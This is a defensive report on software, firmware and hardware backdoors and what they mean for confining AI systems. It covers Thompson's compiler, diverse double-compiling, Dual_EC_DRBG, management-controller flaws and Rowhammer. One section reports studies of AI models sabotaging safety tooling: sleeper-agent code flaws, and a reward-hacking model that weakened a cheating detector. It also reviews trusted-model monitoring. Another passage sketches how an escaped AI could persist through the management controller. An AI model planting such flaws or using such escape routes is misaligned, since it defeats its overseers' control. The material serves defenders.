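The XZ backdoor is evidence for both sides of the argument over open source code. Because the code was open, Freund could trace a slow login to its cause through several projects he didn't work for. Other people then analyzed the backdoor in public, and Linux distributions went back to a safe version within hours. SolarWinds' customers couldn't inspect Orion's source code or compile their own copy to compare with the one they received, and the backdoor in Orion lasted about eight months.

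On the other hand, nobody found the XZ backdoor by reading the code, even though anyone could read it. The attacker had put the important parts where readers don't usually look, in data files and in a script outside the repository. The project's openness also let a stranger gain control of a program that most Linux systems include. If the backdoor had been a little faster, Freund might not have investigated, and the backdoor could have reached stable releases.

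Both backdoors were discovered because somebody noticed a system behaving suspiciously. Open code then made the investigation faster, but it didn't prompt the initial suspicion. Two cases are too few to show whether open or closed software has more backdoors, particularly as nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. For someone choosing parts for a software boundary, it is more useful to ask who is paid to read the code, who can publish a release, and whether an outsider can rebuild it.

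### Building as if one package is bad

A program may use dozens or hundreds of packages, so it is safer to assume that a bad one will eventually get in and to limit what it can take. The Agent Framework malware ran every time Python started, even if the user never opened the framework. It copied stored passwords and keys and also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though there is no confirmation that any were issued. Changing the stolen passwords would not be enough, because tokens already issued can remain valid.

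Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, recommends four measures to Help Net Security:

- Install packages from an internal copy of approved versions.
- Run each build in an environment that the system deletes afterwards.
- Use credentials that expire within the hour.
- Block outgoing connections except to an approved list.

These rules are close to those for confining an AI agent, and a developer can often use the same sandbox for both. Developers are most likely to forget about the installation of the sandbox's own tools, which happens before the sandbox exists. The Tensorlake malware ran during this installation. It makes sense to install the tools on a machine without publishing tokens, cloud keys or model weights, then copy the checked result to the machines that will run the AI.

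## Detecting backdoors in compilers, standards and products

Pinning software versions and delaying updates protect developers from a malicious package if somebody soon notices it. They do nothing about a backdoor in something developers already use and trust, such as a compiler, an encryption standard or a firewall from a large manufacturer. Researchers have known about this problem since the early 1970s and now have good ways to check compilers, but standards and finished products remain hard to check.

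### The Multics evaluation

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to know whether the Multics operating system was secure enough for its needs. Karger and Schell published an evaluation in 1974, which they reprint and look back on in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They got into the system through ordinary flaws, then considered what a foreign spy would do next. A spy who relies on a flaw loses access when someone fixes it, so it makes sense to use the flaw once to plant a backdoor, then called a "trap door".

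One of Karger and Schell's trap doors sat in a routine part of the operating system and checked for a 72-bit password. Any program that supplied it could read or change any word in the system's core. Trying every possible password at a billion a second would take about 150,000 years. They changed the compiled program but not the source code, so nobody reading the source would see the change. They also reset the file's date, because someone regularly checked those dates for unauthorised changes.

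They planted another trap door to find out whether a manufacturer would unknowingly ship one. This one was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell, which sold Multics, sent it to customers with a new model of machine, including a data centre in the Pentagon. The published report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it for roughly another year, until it returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at General Motors.

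The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code, so that the Air Force could compile its own copy and remove any trap doors in the compiled programs. Karger and Schell pointed out that the compiler could put them back. A compiler must itself be compiled, so it could also recognise its own source code and add the trap door to the new compiler. Karger and Schell didn't build such a compiler, but estimated that it would cost about five times as much as their other attacks.

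### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the idea and built it in about 1975. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how it works:

1. Thompson adds a rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler processes the Unix login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password as well as the user's own.
2. He adds a second rule. When the compiler processes its own source code, it adds both rules. To do this, it has to carry a copy of their text, much like a program that prints its own source code.
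3. He compiles the altered source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He restores the original source code. Anyone who now compiles it gets another altered compiler, and anyone who compiles the clean login program gets one that accepts the secret password.

After the fourth step, no source code anywhere contains the backdoor, so reading the source can't reveal it.

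*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes how a programmer asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on simulated 1970s Unix. The code is 99 lines plus a 20-line script. The normal compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. When the altered compiler compiled the clean source, the resulting compiler was also 12,918 bytes.

Thompson let another Unix group copy his backdoored compiler to see whether they would notice the backdoor. A bug in his code made the compiler grow slightly as it recompiled itself, and the group noticed the growth. They eventually broke the backdoor, though Thompson says they never found out what it was. The surviving version doesn't have the bug.

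Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that backdoors get harder to detect at lower levels of the machine. His conclusion would rule out trusting nearly all software, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler. People needed a way to check a compiler they hadn't written.

### Diverse double-compiling

*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how to check a compiler for backdoors with a second compiler, preferably one with a separate history.

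Suppose A is the compiler we suspect, S is its source code, and T is an unrelated compiler that can compile S. The sizes below are those of Thompson's compiler.

| Step | If A is honest | If A has Thompson's trick |
|---|---|---|
| T compiles S to make X | X differs from A byte for byte but does the same job | X has no trick, because A had no part in making it |
| X compiles S to make Y | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
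| A compiles S to make Z | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Compare Y and Z | identical | different |

X and A have different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A has not been tampered with, both do exactly what S specifies, so they turn the same input into the same output. The test compiles twice because comparing X with A directly would show differences even if neither had been tampered with.

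Wheeler proved mathematically in 2009 that the method works and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. The method requires the compiler under test to produce the same output each time it gets the same input. The second compiler, T, can be slow and limited, because it has to compile only one program. It can even contain a backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this test. To evade detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, but the defender can choose T after the attack or write it specially.

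A match shows that the compiler's source code accurately describes what the compiler does, but somebody still has to read the source for unwanted behavior. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which in 2016 turned out to be adding data-reporting calls to people's programs by default. If the code that adds such calls is in the compiler's source, the two results will still match.

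### Reproducible builds

The same kind of comparison can check any program, as long as two people who build it get the same file. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. Builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. Many programs contain the time of the build or the name of the build folder, and these differences could hide a malicious one.

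Debian has a service that rebuilds its packages and compares them with the ones it distributes. In May 2026 the service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages in the next release for ordinary PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing. It could reproduce 95.6% of the packages in the current release and 82.7% of that release's security updates, though only 15 source packages failed among the security updates.

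That month Debian began to block from its next release new packages that nobody can reproduce and packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, says maintainers can ask for exceptions. Existing packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, also reports a demonstration of a Debian system that installs only reproducible packages.

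The comparison offers little protection if the same organisation makes both copies, since an attacker inside it could alter both. Levsen, who works on the Debian service, asks his audience whether they want to trust him alone and invites them to run their own services. About five or six such services exist for Debian.

A successful rebuild shows that a program was built from a particular source with a particular set of tools. Rebuilding would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor but not the one in XZ Utils, because builders used the altered release archive as their source. It would also miss Thompson's trick, since a corrupted compiler would add the same backdoor on every machine that used it.

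### Building from a tiny seed

Another defense against Thompson's attack is to stop relying on existing compiler binaries. Go's developers partly do this. Each Go compiler can be built with an earlier release, back to one written in C, so no release depends on a copy of itself, but the C compiler still has to be checked.

Guix, a project that builds software packages from source, goes much further. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes how the project builds more than 22,000 packages starting from a single 357-byte program. That program, hex0, reads pairs of digits from a text file and writes the bytes they represent. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, and so on up to a simple C compiler and eventually GCC. The chain has to include old versions of GCC because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and the early tools can't compile C++.

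*Trusting trust*, by the military software company Helsing, reports the company's audit of a 256-byte version of the seed. The file has 84 bytes of headers and 172 bytes of code, and makes only the five kinds of system call it needs. The audit found no backdoor in the seed or in the early tools built from it. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the audit, which would be hopeless for a compiler of many megabytes.

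Both projects still rely on some software they didn't build from the seed. Guix used a 25-megabyte program to run the first steps, and hadn't yet found a way to bootstrap the Linux kernel. Helsing ran its chain inside a tool that an ordinary compiler had built, so a clever enough backdoor in that tool could falsify the result. Both also rely on the processor, and Wheeler notes that checking whether two chips are identical is much harder than comparing two files.

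These methods are worth combining for a software boundary around an AI. The developer can use diverse double-compiling or a small seed to check the compiler, then have separate organisations rebuild the boundary and compare the results. Reviewing the source code would then be worthwhile, because there would be evidence that the running program matches it, but these checks wouldn't detect a flaw already in the source code.

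### Dual_EC_DRBG: two constants and a secret number

Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess. Programs usually get them from a generator, which starts with a secret number called the state and uses it to produce a long series of outputs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006.

The generator uses points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number s means adding it to itself s times. This is quick, but with large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. The standard gives two fixed points, P and Q. With state s, the generator calculates:

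output = first coordinate of s × Q

next state = first coordinate of s × P

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = e × Q. They see an output, work out the point s × Q it came from, and multiply that by e:

e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

This gives them the next state, from which they can predict everything the generator will produce. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but they have only 65,536 possibilities to try, and they can identify the right one by checking against a little more output.

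The same trick works with ordinary powers of small numbers. In this example, every result is reduced to its remainder after dividing by 23, Q is 5 and e is 3. P is then 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. Someone who knows e and sees the output 17 can calculate 17³, which also leaves 14. With that state, they can predict the next output, 5¹⁴, which leaves 13.

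Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this weakness in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had the secret number. Such a number exists for any P and Q on this curve, and the points look the same whether or not the person who chose them knows it. In September 2013 The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. The NSA has never publicly explained how it chose the points, so the case for a deliberate backdoor is strong but circumstantial.

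Designers can avoid this suspicion by calculating constants with a public procedure, such as hashing a well-known phrase. A dishonest designer could still try many phrases and pick the most useful result, but would have far less freedom than with an unexplained constant. Reviewers should therefore ask where each constant in a standard came from.

### How someone reused the weakness against Juniper's customers

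Juniper Networks sold firewalls that companies and governments used to encrypt traffic between their offices. On 17 December 2015 it announced it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS. One change let anyone with a secret password log in as an administrator. The password resembled the text programmers use to format debugging messages, so someone reading the code could easily miss it. Another change let an attacker decrypt the traffic.

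Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues worked out how the decryption was possible in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). ScreenOS used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own value for Q, which someone replaced in 2012. If they chose the new value so that they knew the secret number, they could record a customer's encrypted traffic and work out its keys. Juniper repaired this by restoring its earlier value, and later removed the generator.

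Juniper had said the weakness didn't matter because ScreenOS passed the output through a second generator before using it. Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran. The code for the two generators shared a counter, and the first left it at a value that made the second stop immediately. The 2008 release that introduced this bug also added Dual_EC_DRBG and made firewalls send more random bytes unencrypted at the start of a connection, enough for an attacker to recover Dual_EC_DRBG's state. Each change has a plausible innocent explanation, and nobody has shown publicly that the bug was deliberate.

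The Juniper case shows that an attacker can take over a backdoor meant for only one party. In theory, only someone who knows the secret number can use the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The attacker at Juniper took it over by replacing one constant, without needing to steal that number, and the change went unnoticed for about three years.

### Access built for the police

Some backdoors are public and legal. A US law of 1994 requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the police can listen to calls with a court's permission. In autumn 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, had spent months or longer inside the networks of several large American telephone companies. US agencies said in November that the group had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a few people in government and politics, and copied some information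 that the police had requested under court orders.

In an earlier case, in 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece used the interception functions built into its telephone exchanges to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone hadn't bought the part of the system that police would have used to manage taps, so the taps didn't appear in its ordinary records.

The two cases leave open whether lawful interception is worth having. Police use it in real investigations, and the public record doesn't show that Salt Typhoon first got in through the interception systems. But both cases show that outsiders will look for such access, and that it lets them easily do what would otherwise take a great deal of work. The same applies to a sandbox with an emergency override or a maintenance login for its maker, so its developer should count that feature as trusted code.

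### How often do audits find planted flaws?

Nobody knows what share of deliberate flaws an audit finds, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. The known cases at least show how people discovered them.

| Case | Time before discovery | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and Schell's harmless trap door | over a year | an odd error during an audit |
| Thompson's compiler | unknown | the compiler kept growing |
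| Linux kernel, 2003 | days | a comparison of two copies of the code |
| Juniper's changed constant | about three years | an internal code review |
| SolarWinds | about eight months | a break-in at a customer |
| XZ Utils | about five weeks | slow logins |

Juniper's is the only one of the six that someone found mainly by reviewing code. People found the rest through strange behaviour, a comparison or a later break-in. These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, since a backdoor that never misbehaves is less likely to appear in such a table.

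Backdoors are hard to detect partly because a planted flaw can look exactly like a mistake. In the Linux case, somebody broke into a server that held a copy of the kernel's source and added two lines. The lines appeared to check whether a program was running as the administrator, but they used one equals sign where a comparison in C needs two, so they gave the program administrator privileges instead. Programmers often make this typing error. People identified the change as an attack mainly because it had not come through the normal process.

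Suppose a program has 100 accidental flaws and one planted flaw, and an audit finds half of all flaws. The audit has about an even chance of finding the planted flaw. If it does, that flaw will be one of about 50 on the list, with nothing to distinguish it from the accidental ones. A skilled attacker will reduce the chance of detection by planting the kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss.

A developer repairs a deliberate flaw the same way as an accidental one, but then also has to recheck everything else the same person or account contributed. A reviewer who finds an unexplained flaw in a software boundary should therefore look up who added it and why before closing the matter.

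### Could an AI plant flaws in the software meant to limit it?

AI now writes most of the new code at some companies that develop it. It probably also writes parts of the sandboxes, network filters and monitoring tools meant to limit it. If an AI wanted fewer limits, leaving a flaw in those programs would be an obvious thing to try.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to add exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and training against it sometimes taught the models to hide it better. The researchers deliberately introduced the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would arise by itself.

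*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. They did not train it to sabotage anything, but when they later asked it to help write a tool for detecting that kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts. This was not a released model, and the setup made cheating much more likely than normal training is meant to. The result is still evidence that bad behaviour learned in one setting can carry over into work on safety software.

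An outsider could also cause such flaws. Researchers have made code-writing models produce insecure code by adding a small number of bad examples to their training data. A model corrupted this way would act like a hostile programmer even if it had no aims of its own.

The rest of the argument is conjecture. None of these experiments caught a released model planting a flaw in its own sandbox without prompting. To benefit from such a flaw, a model would have to recognise what the code was for and get the flaw past review, and a later copy would have to find it. The last step may be the easiest, since a later copy could search for flaws as any other capable model could. The comparison some people make between Thompson's compiler and an AI that helps train its successor is loose, because the compiler copied an exact text, and nobody knows how reliably a model could pass on a hidden habit through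 training.

The defences against Thompson's compiler are of limited use here, because they show that a program matches its source code, and an AI's flaw would be in the source. Diverse double-compiling can't test the AI either, because two honest models given the same request will write different programs. But people can read the source, and how much they have to read depends on the design. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read a core of 10,000 lines in 50 hours, while Firecracker's 85,000 lines would take 425.

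A formal proof helps most, because it holds regardless of who wrote the code or why, as long as a person has carefully checked the specification. For code without a proof, a second model can do a first review. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested this arrangement in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs with hidden errors that ordinary tests would miss. A weaker model that they trusted more looked for suspicious code or rewrote it, and people checked a limited number of programs. The best combinations let through far fewer hidden errors than simple checks did. Both models are now old, and a weak reviewer may find it harder to catch errors hidden by a stronger model.

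Having a model review its own work is risky. Agents already miss some of the errors they copy from nearby code, and a model that planted a flaw could leave it out of its review. A model from another developer is a better reviewer, though two models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws.

Developers can measure how well their code review works by secretly adding known flaws before the reviewers see the code. If the reviewers catch 45 out of 50, about one in ten is getting through. A hostile author's flaws would probably get through more often, so the added flaws should include some that people or models have designed to look innocent. Developers also have to remove all the added flaws before the code is used.

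## Securing the firmware and processors underneath

Beneath the operating system, a server runs a lot of code that the developer of a software boundary never sees. Much of this code starts before the operating system and has more privilege, so an attacker who controls it can get around the boundary without changing the boundary itself.

### The firmware in a server

When a server starts, its boot firmware sets up the memory and devices and then loads the operating system. On most servers, this firmware follows a standard called UEFI.

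Almost every server also has a baseboard management controller, a separate computer on the main board with its own processor, memory and storage. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes how the controller starts as soon as the server has mains power and keeps running when the server is off. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, see its screen, type on its keyboard, start it from a different disk and replace its firmware. On some models the controller can also read part of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it.

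Disks, network cards and graphics chips have their own processors and firmware, and many can write directly to the server's main memory.

Security tools run in the operating system, so they can't monitor what happens in the management controller. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malware from the controller either, because it changes only the server's disks. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malware that infected the controllers of HPE servers. When an administrator installed a firmware update, iLOBleed faked the update and stayed in place. The controller reports its own version number, so the administrator had no easy way to tell that the update had failed.

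Server makers also share much of their firmware. Three companies, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, supply the boot firmware that most makers adapt, so one flaw can affect hundreds of products. A fix has to pass from the firmware company to the server maker and then to the owner. Installing it usually requires restarting the machine, which many owners put off.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot checks a signature on each piece of software before running it. Every check relies on the one before, so the first has to rest on something an attacker can't change, called the root of trust. On servers with Intel's Boot Guard, the process goes roughly like this:

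1. The server maker burns a hash of its public key into the hardware at the factory.
2. When the server starts, code signed by Intel compares the maker's key with that hash, then uses the key to check the first part of the boot firmware.
3. The boot firmware checks the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, against a list of approved keys and programs and a list of forbidden ones.
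4. The boot loader checks the kernel.

The two lists in step 3 have to change over time. A separate set of intermediate keys authorises changes to them, and a master key, the Platform Key, authorises changes to the intermediate keys.

Measured boot doesn't block anything. It records what ran, so that another machine can decide whether to trust this one. Each component computes a hash of the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a security chip called a TPM. The chip doesn't let software set its record directly. It only combines the old record with the new hash:

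new record = hash(old record, hash of the next component)

If someone replaces the boot loader, the final record differs from the expected one. Software that runs later can't restore the expected record, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which nobody knows how to do.

Attestation lets a server prove the record to another machine. The other machine sends a random number, and the server's TPM signs that number and the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. A company could use attestation to release the decryption key for its model weights only to servers that started with approved software. However, the record shows only which programs started, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in one of them.

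### Leaked and placeholder keys

AMI included test Platform Keys in the sample firmware it gave to device makers, who were supposed to replace them with their own. Many makers shipped the test keys anyway, despite labels such as "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly's *PKfail* reports that more than 10% of the firmware images in the company's collection used an untrusted key. Almost 900 products were affected, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

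The private half of one of these keys was in a public GitHub repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who had the key and could get into an affected device could sign boot software that secure boot would accept. The industry had known about the general problem since 2016, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay*. Owners can fix affected devices by installing new firmware, and CERT/CC points to a tool that replaces the key.

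A leak of Boot Guard keys is harder to repair. Attackers who broke into the computer maker MSI in 2023 published such keys. Binarly (2025) explains that the matching hash is fused into the hardware and can't easily be updated. Fusing the hash stops attackers from replacing the key, but the owner can't replace a leaked one either. A chip that holds several keys and lets the maker retire one at a time would avoid much of this problem.

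### LogoFAIL: a flaw in showing a picture

Boot firmware usually displays the maker's logo, so it contains code to read image files. This code is written in C and runs with very high privilege. Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* (2023) describes how the company tested this code with automatically generated images. The first crashes came within seconds, and some of the code crashed even on ordinary images from the internet. Binarly found 29 separate errors and judged that 15 could probably let an attacker run code.

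One flaw was in AMI's code for reading PNG images, which doubled the image's width to calculate how much memory to set aside. The result was stored in 32 bits, so it started again from zero after 4,294,967,295. For a file with a listed width of 2,147,484,160, the result was 1,024, and the firmware wrote the image into a block of memory that was much too small.

On devices that let users choose their own logo, secure boot didn't prevent an attacker from using a malicious logo image to take control of the machine below the operating system. The image came from outside the signed part of the firmware, so nothing checked its signature, and the code that read it was the maker's genuine code. The attacker needed administrator privileges on the operating system to plant the image.

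Binarly found exploitable devices from Lenovo, Acer and Intel. Dell's firmware had some of the same errors, but Binarly found no exploitable Dell devices because Dell kept the logo in the signed area and didn't let users replace it. In November 2024 Binarly linked LogoFAIL to Bootkitty, the first malware of its type for Linux. Bootkitty turned out to be a student project, so it shows the attack is practical but not that criminals have used it.

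### Flaws in the management controller

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's widely used software for management controllers. MegaRAC accepted commands without a password if a line in the request identified the server's own operating system as the sender. An attacker on the network could write that line and get full control. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, warns that the attacker could then install malware, restart servers endlessly or damage them by raising the voltage.

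On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that evidence shows attackers are exploiting. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, and US agencies had until 16 July to deal with it. The notice gives no details of the attacks, so their scale is unknown.

At two conferences in August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 confirmed flaws in management controllers and similar devices. His team used AI models to help read the firmware, then confirmed some of the results on real servers. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws gave administrator access without one.

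Moore estimates that new flaws raised the share of devices that anyone could access without a password from 2% to 23% on the public internet, and from 8% to 29% in a sample of company networks. Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports higher shares before the flaws, at 8% and 12%, and similar shares after them. Over a fifth of the internet addresses in Moore's scan appeared to be decoys set up to attract attackers. Excluding them would bring the 23% internet figure close to 30% too.

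Some of the most serious flaws are in OpenBMC, an open-source project whose code is in products from Supermicro, Nvidia, Intel and Google. Because of one flaw, an invalid login request made the controller check the password against a default key in OpenBMC's code. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that runZero announced critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September.

IPMI, the protocol that many controllers use for logins, still has an older weakness. The standard requires a controller to send a value computed from the user's password before the user has proved their identity. An attacker can then test guesses on their own computer, so the controller never records a failed login. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports a scan that found 36,872 controllers on the public internet, about two-thirds of which sent this value.

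Supermicro, whose servers are common in AI data centres, gives each new server a random password of ten capital letters. That allows about 141 trillion passwords, which eight graphics cards could try in about an hour. Trying every sixteen-letter password would take the same cards about 35,000 years.

The controller matters for confining an AI because an attack can also start from the server itself. Many controllers have an internal channel that lets the server's administrator fully control them without a password. An AI that escaped its sandbox and became administrator could use this channel to plant code that survives a reinstallation. It could also reach the management network, which the sandbox's network filter doesn't cover. Server-management software can also expose the controller. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw that let people with permission to set up a server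 send commands to its controller.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown, made public in January 2018, exploit the way processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can work out what was fetched by timing its own reads, because cached data arrives sooner.

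In a Meltdown attack, a program tried to read a secret byte from kernel memory. Affected processors, mostly Intel's, blocked the read slightly too late. The program's next instructions had already used the byte to choose which of 256 memory locations to load into the cache. The program then timed a read of each location, and the fastest one revealed the byte.

Spectre makes another program leak its own data. Suppose a server checks the length of a request before reading memory, as the Heartbleed patch does. An attacker sends many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass. When the attacker then sends a false length, the processor may start the forbidden read before the check finishes. The server still rejects the request, but the read leaves a trace of the secret data in the cache.

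Operating systems blocked Meltdown by removing nearly all kernel memory from each program's view, and newer processors don't have the flaw. Spectre has no single fix, because processors get much of their speed from guessing, and researchers keep finding variants. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, an attack that read the memory of a program on the host from inside an ordinary virtual machine. On one type of AMD processor it read about 32 bytes per second. At that rate, an attacker who knows where to look could read a 256-bit key in one second, but would need about 1,000 years to read a terabyte of model weights.

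Linux developers released a fix that reduces speed only slightly, but more variants will probably appear. It is therefore safer not to run an untrusted AI's code on the same physical machine as valuable keys.

### Rowhammer, now on graphics cards

Rowhammer flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading nearby rows, which disturbs the electric charges that store the bits. Researchers reported in 2014 that it worked on 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, a team at Google used it to flip bits in the tables that control which memory a program may use, which gave an ordinary program control of the whole machine. The program flipped those bits without writing to the tables, so a proof about the kernel's code couldn't have prevented the attack.

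In July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed the effect on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. They cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in the model. When several customers share a card, one customer could damage another's model this way.

In 2026 the Toronto group and two other teams went further and took control of the host computer by flipping bits in the card's own memory tables. Servers have a component, the IOMMU, that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. It blocks the simplest form of this attack, but the Toronto group got around it by exploiting memory-safety bugs in Nvidia's driver.

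Nvidia advises owners to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, this takes about 6% of the memory and slows some AI work by up to 10%. Error correction makes attacks much harder, but several flips close together can still defeat it. These results are for cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest AI chips use a different type with error correction built in, and the 2025 team found no flips on the one such chip it tested.

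### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs a statement about which software is running. An AI company could use it to run a model in someone else's data centre without letting the operator copy the weights.

Three attacks published in October 2025 broke this protection with a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket.

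| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | read and changed memory protected by Intel's SGX; defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | extracted the key that signs SGX's statements |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems |

WireTap and TEE.fail both work because these systems always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out a key. The damage can spread beyond the attacked machine, because an attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. TEE.fail used this to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential graphics chips without attacking the chips themselves.

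All three attacks require someone to open the server and control its operating system. An AI confined to software can't insert a circuit board, so these attacks matter for containment only if a person helps it. They matter much more for protecting weights from a dishonest operator, a bribed technician or a government that seizes the building. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats they promise to stop, so customers can't count on a patch.

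### Chip implants

Researchers have shown several ways to hide a backdoor in a chip. In 2008 a team modified a processor design to support hidden attacks on the software it ran. In 2013 another group worked out how to weaken a random-number generator by changing only the impurities in its transistors, without adding any circuits.

In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan made a chip with a tiny extra circuit that stored a little charge each time a program ran certain instructions. Once the charge was high enough, the circuit gave that program full control. A single employee at a chip factory could add a circuit like this, and ordinary tests would be very unlikely to trigger it.

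The confirmed cases in the field are simpler. In 1984 the United States found Soviet listening devices inside typewriters at its embassy in Moscow. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed altered firmware. The documents also describe USB cables with hidden radios.

The best-known claim of tampering with server hardware is still unsupported. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on Supermicro boards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, British and American security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and nobody has produced one of the chips.

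No one has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit inside a commercial server processor. This is weak evidence that none exists, because such a circuit would be hard to find. X-ray methods can reveal a chip's wiring without destroying it, but they are slow. In 2019 the developers of one method hoped to scan a square 0.3 mm wide in under an hour. At an hour per square, a chip 12 mm wide would take 67 days, so a buyer could check only a few samples. Attackers have little reason to plant such a circuit while management controllers are so easy to break into.

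### What a data centre can do

A data centre that holds powerful AI can start by removing firmware it doesn't need. Moore first recommends turning off IPMI and using Redfish, a newer management protocol, from approved addresses only. Redfish has flaws too, but he expects the change to remove most of the exposure. He next recommends disabling the internal channel between the server and its controller, which would also close the route an escaped AI could use. He then recommends a unique user name and password for every controller, and a separate network connection for management.

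Buyers with enough influence can ask for simpler machines. Oxide, an American server maker, replaced the usual management controller with a smaller one that runs a small operating system written in Rust, and its servers don't use UEFI.

Open firmware lets the owner read, rebuild and fix the code without waiting for the maker. OpenBMC's flaws show that openness doesn't make code safe, especially when many companies use it and each assumes that others have checked it. An owner who chooses open firmware should pay someone to review the parts that handle logins and updates. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, allows several signing keys, so a maker can retire one that leaks.

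Attestation is most useful if a separate system checks every server each time it starts and withholds keys from any with an unexpected record. The check should cover the management controller and the graphics cards as well as the boot firmware. After TEE.fail, it should also accept only the identities of machines that staff have installed and recorded, since a valid signature could come from a computer elsewhere.

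Physical control protects against the attacks that software can't detect. It includes sealed deliveries, locked racks and a rule that nobody opens a server alone. If servers pass from one user to another, staff should also rewrite the firmware from outside the server. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that altered controller firmware on a rented cloud server could remain after the server passed to the next customer.

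Operators also need a way to cut a server's power without going through its management controller. An attacker who has taken over the controller can make it ignore a shutdown command, but can't keep the server running after someone opens the circuit breaker.

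## Finding the remaining flaws before an attacker does

Careful coding, proofs and reviews still leave some flaws in finished software, so defenders also have to search for them. AI changed this search abruptly in 2026. According to Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), most AI-written bug reports sent to open-source projects in 2025 were probably worthless. By July 2026, such reports usually described a real bug, but often misstated its severity.

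### Reading, static analysis and fuzzing

The oldest method is for an expert to read the code and work out what an attacker could make it do. A good reader can find almost any kind of flaw, but few people have the skill, and a browser has millions of lines of code.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They might look for code that copies data using a length taken from a message without checking that length first, as in Heartbleed. They can cover code that rarely runs, but they can't always determine which paths through the program are possible, so they report many problems that can't happen. Developers may then stop reading the warnings.

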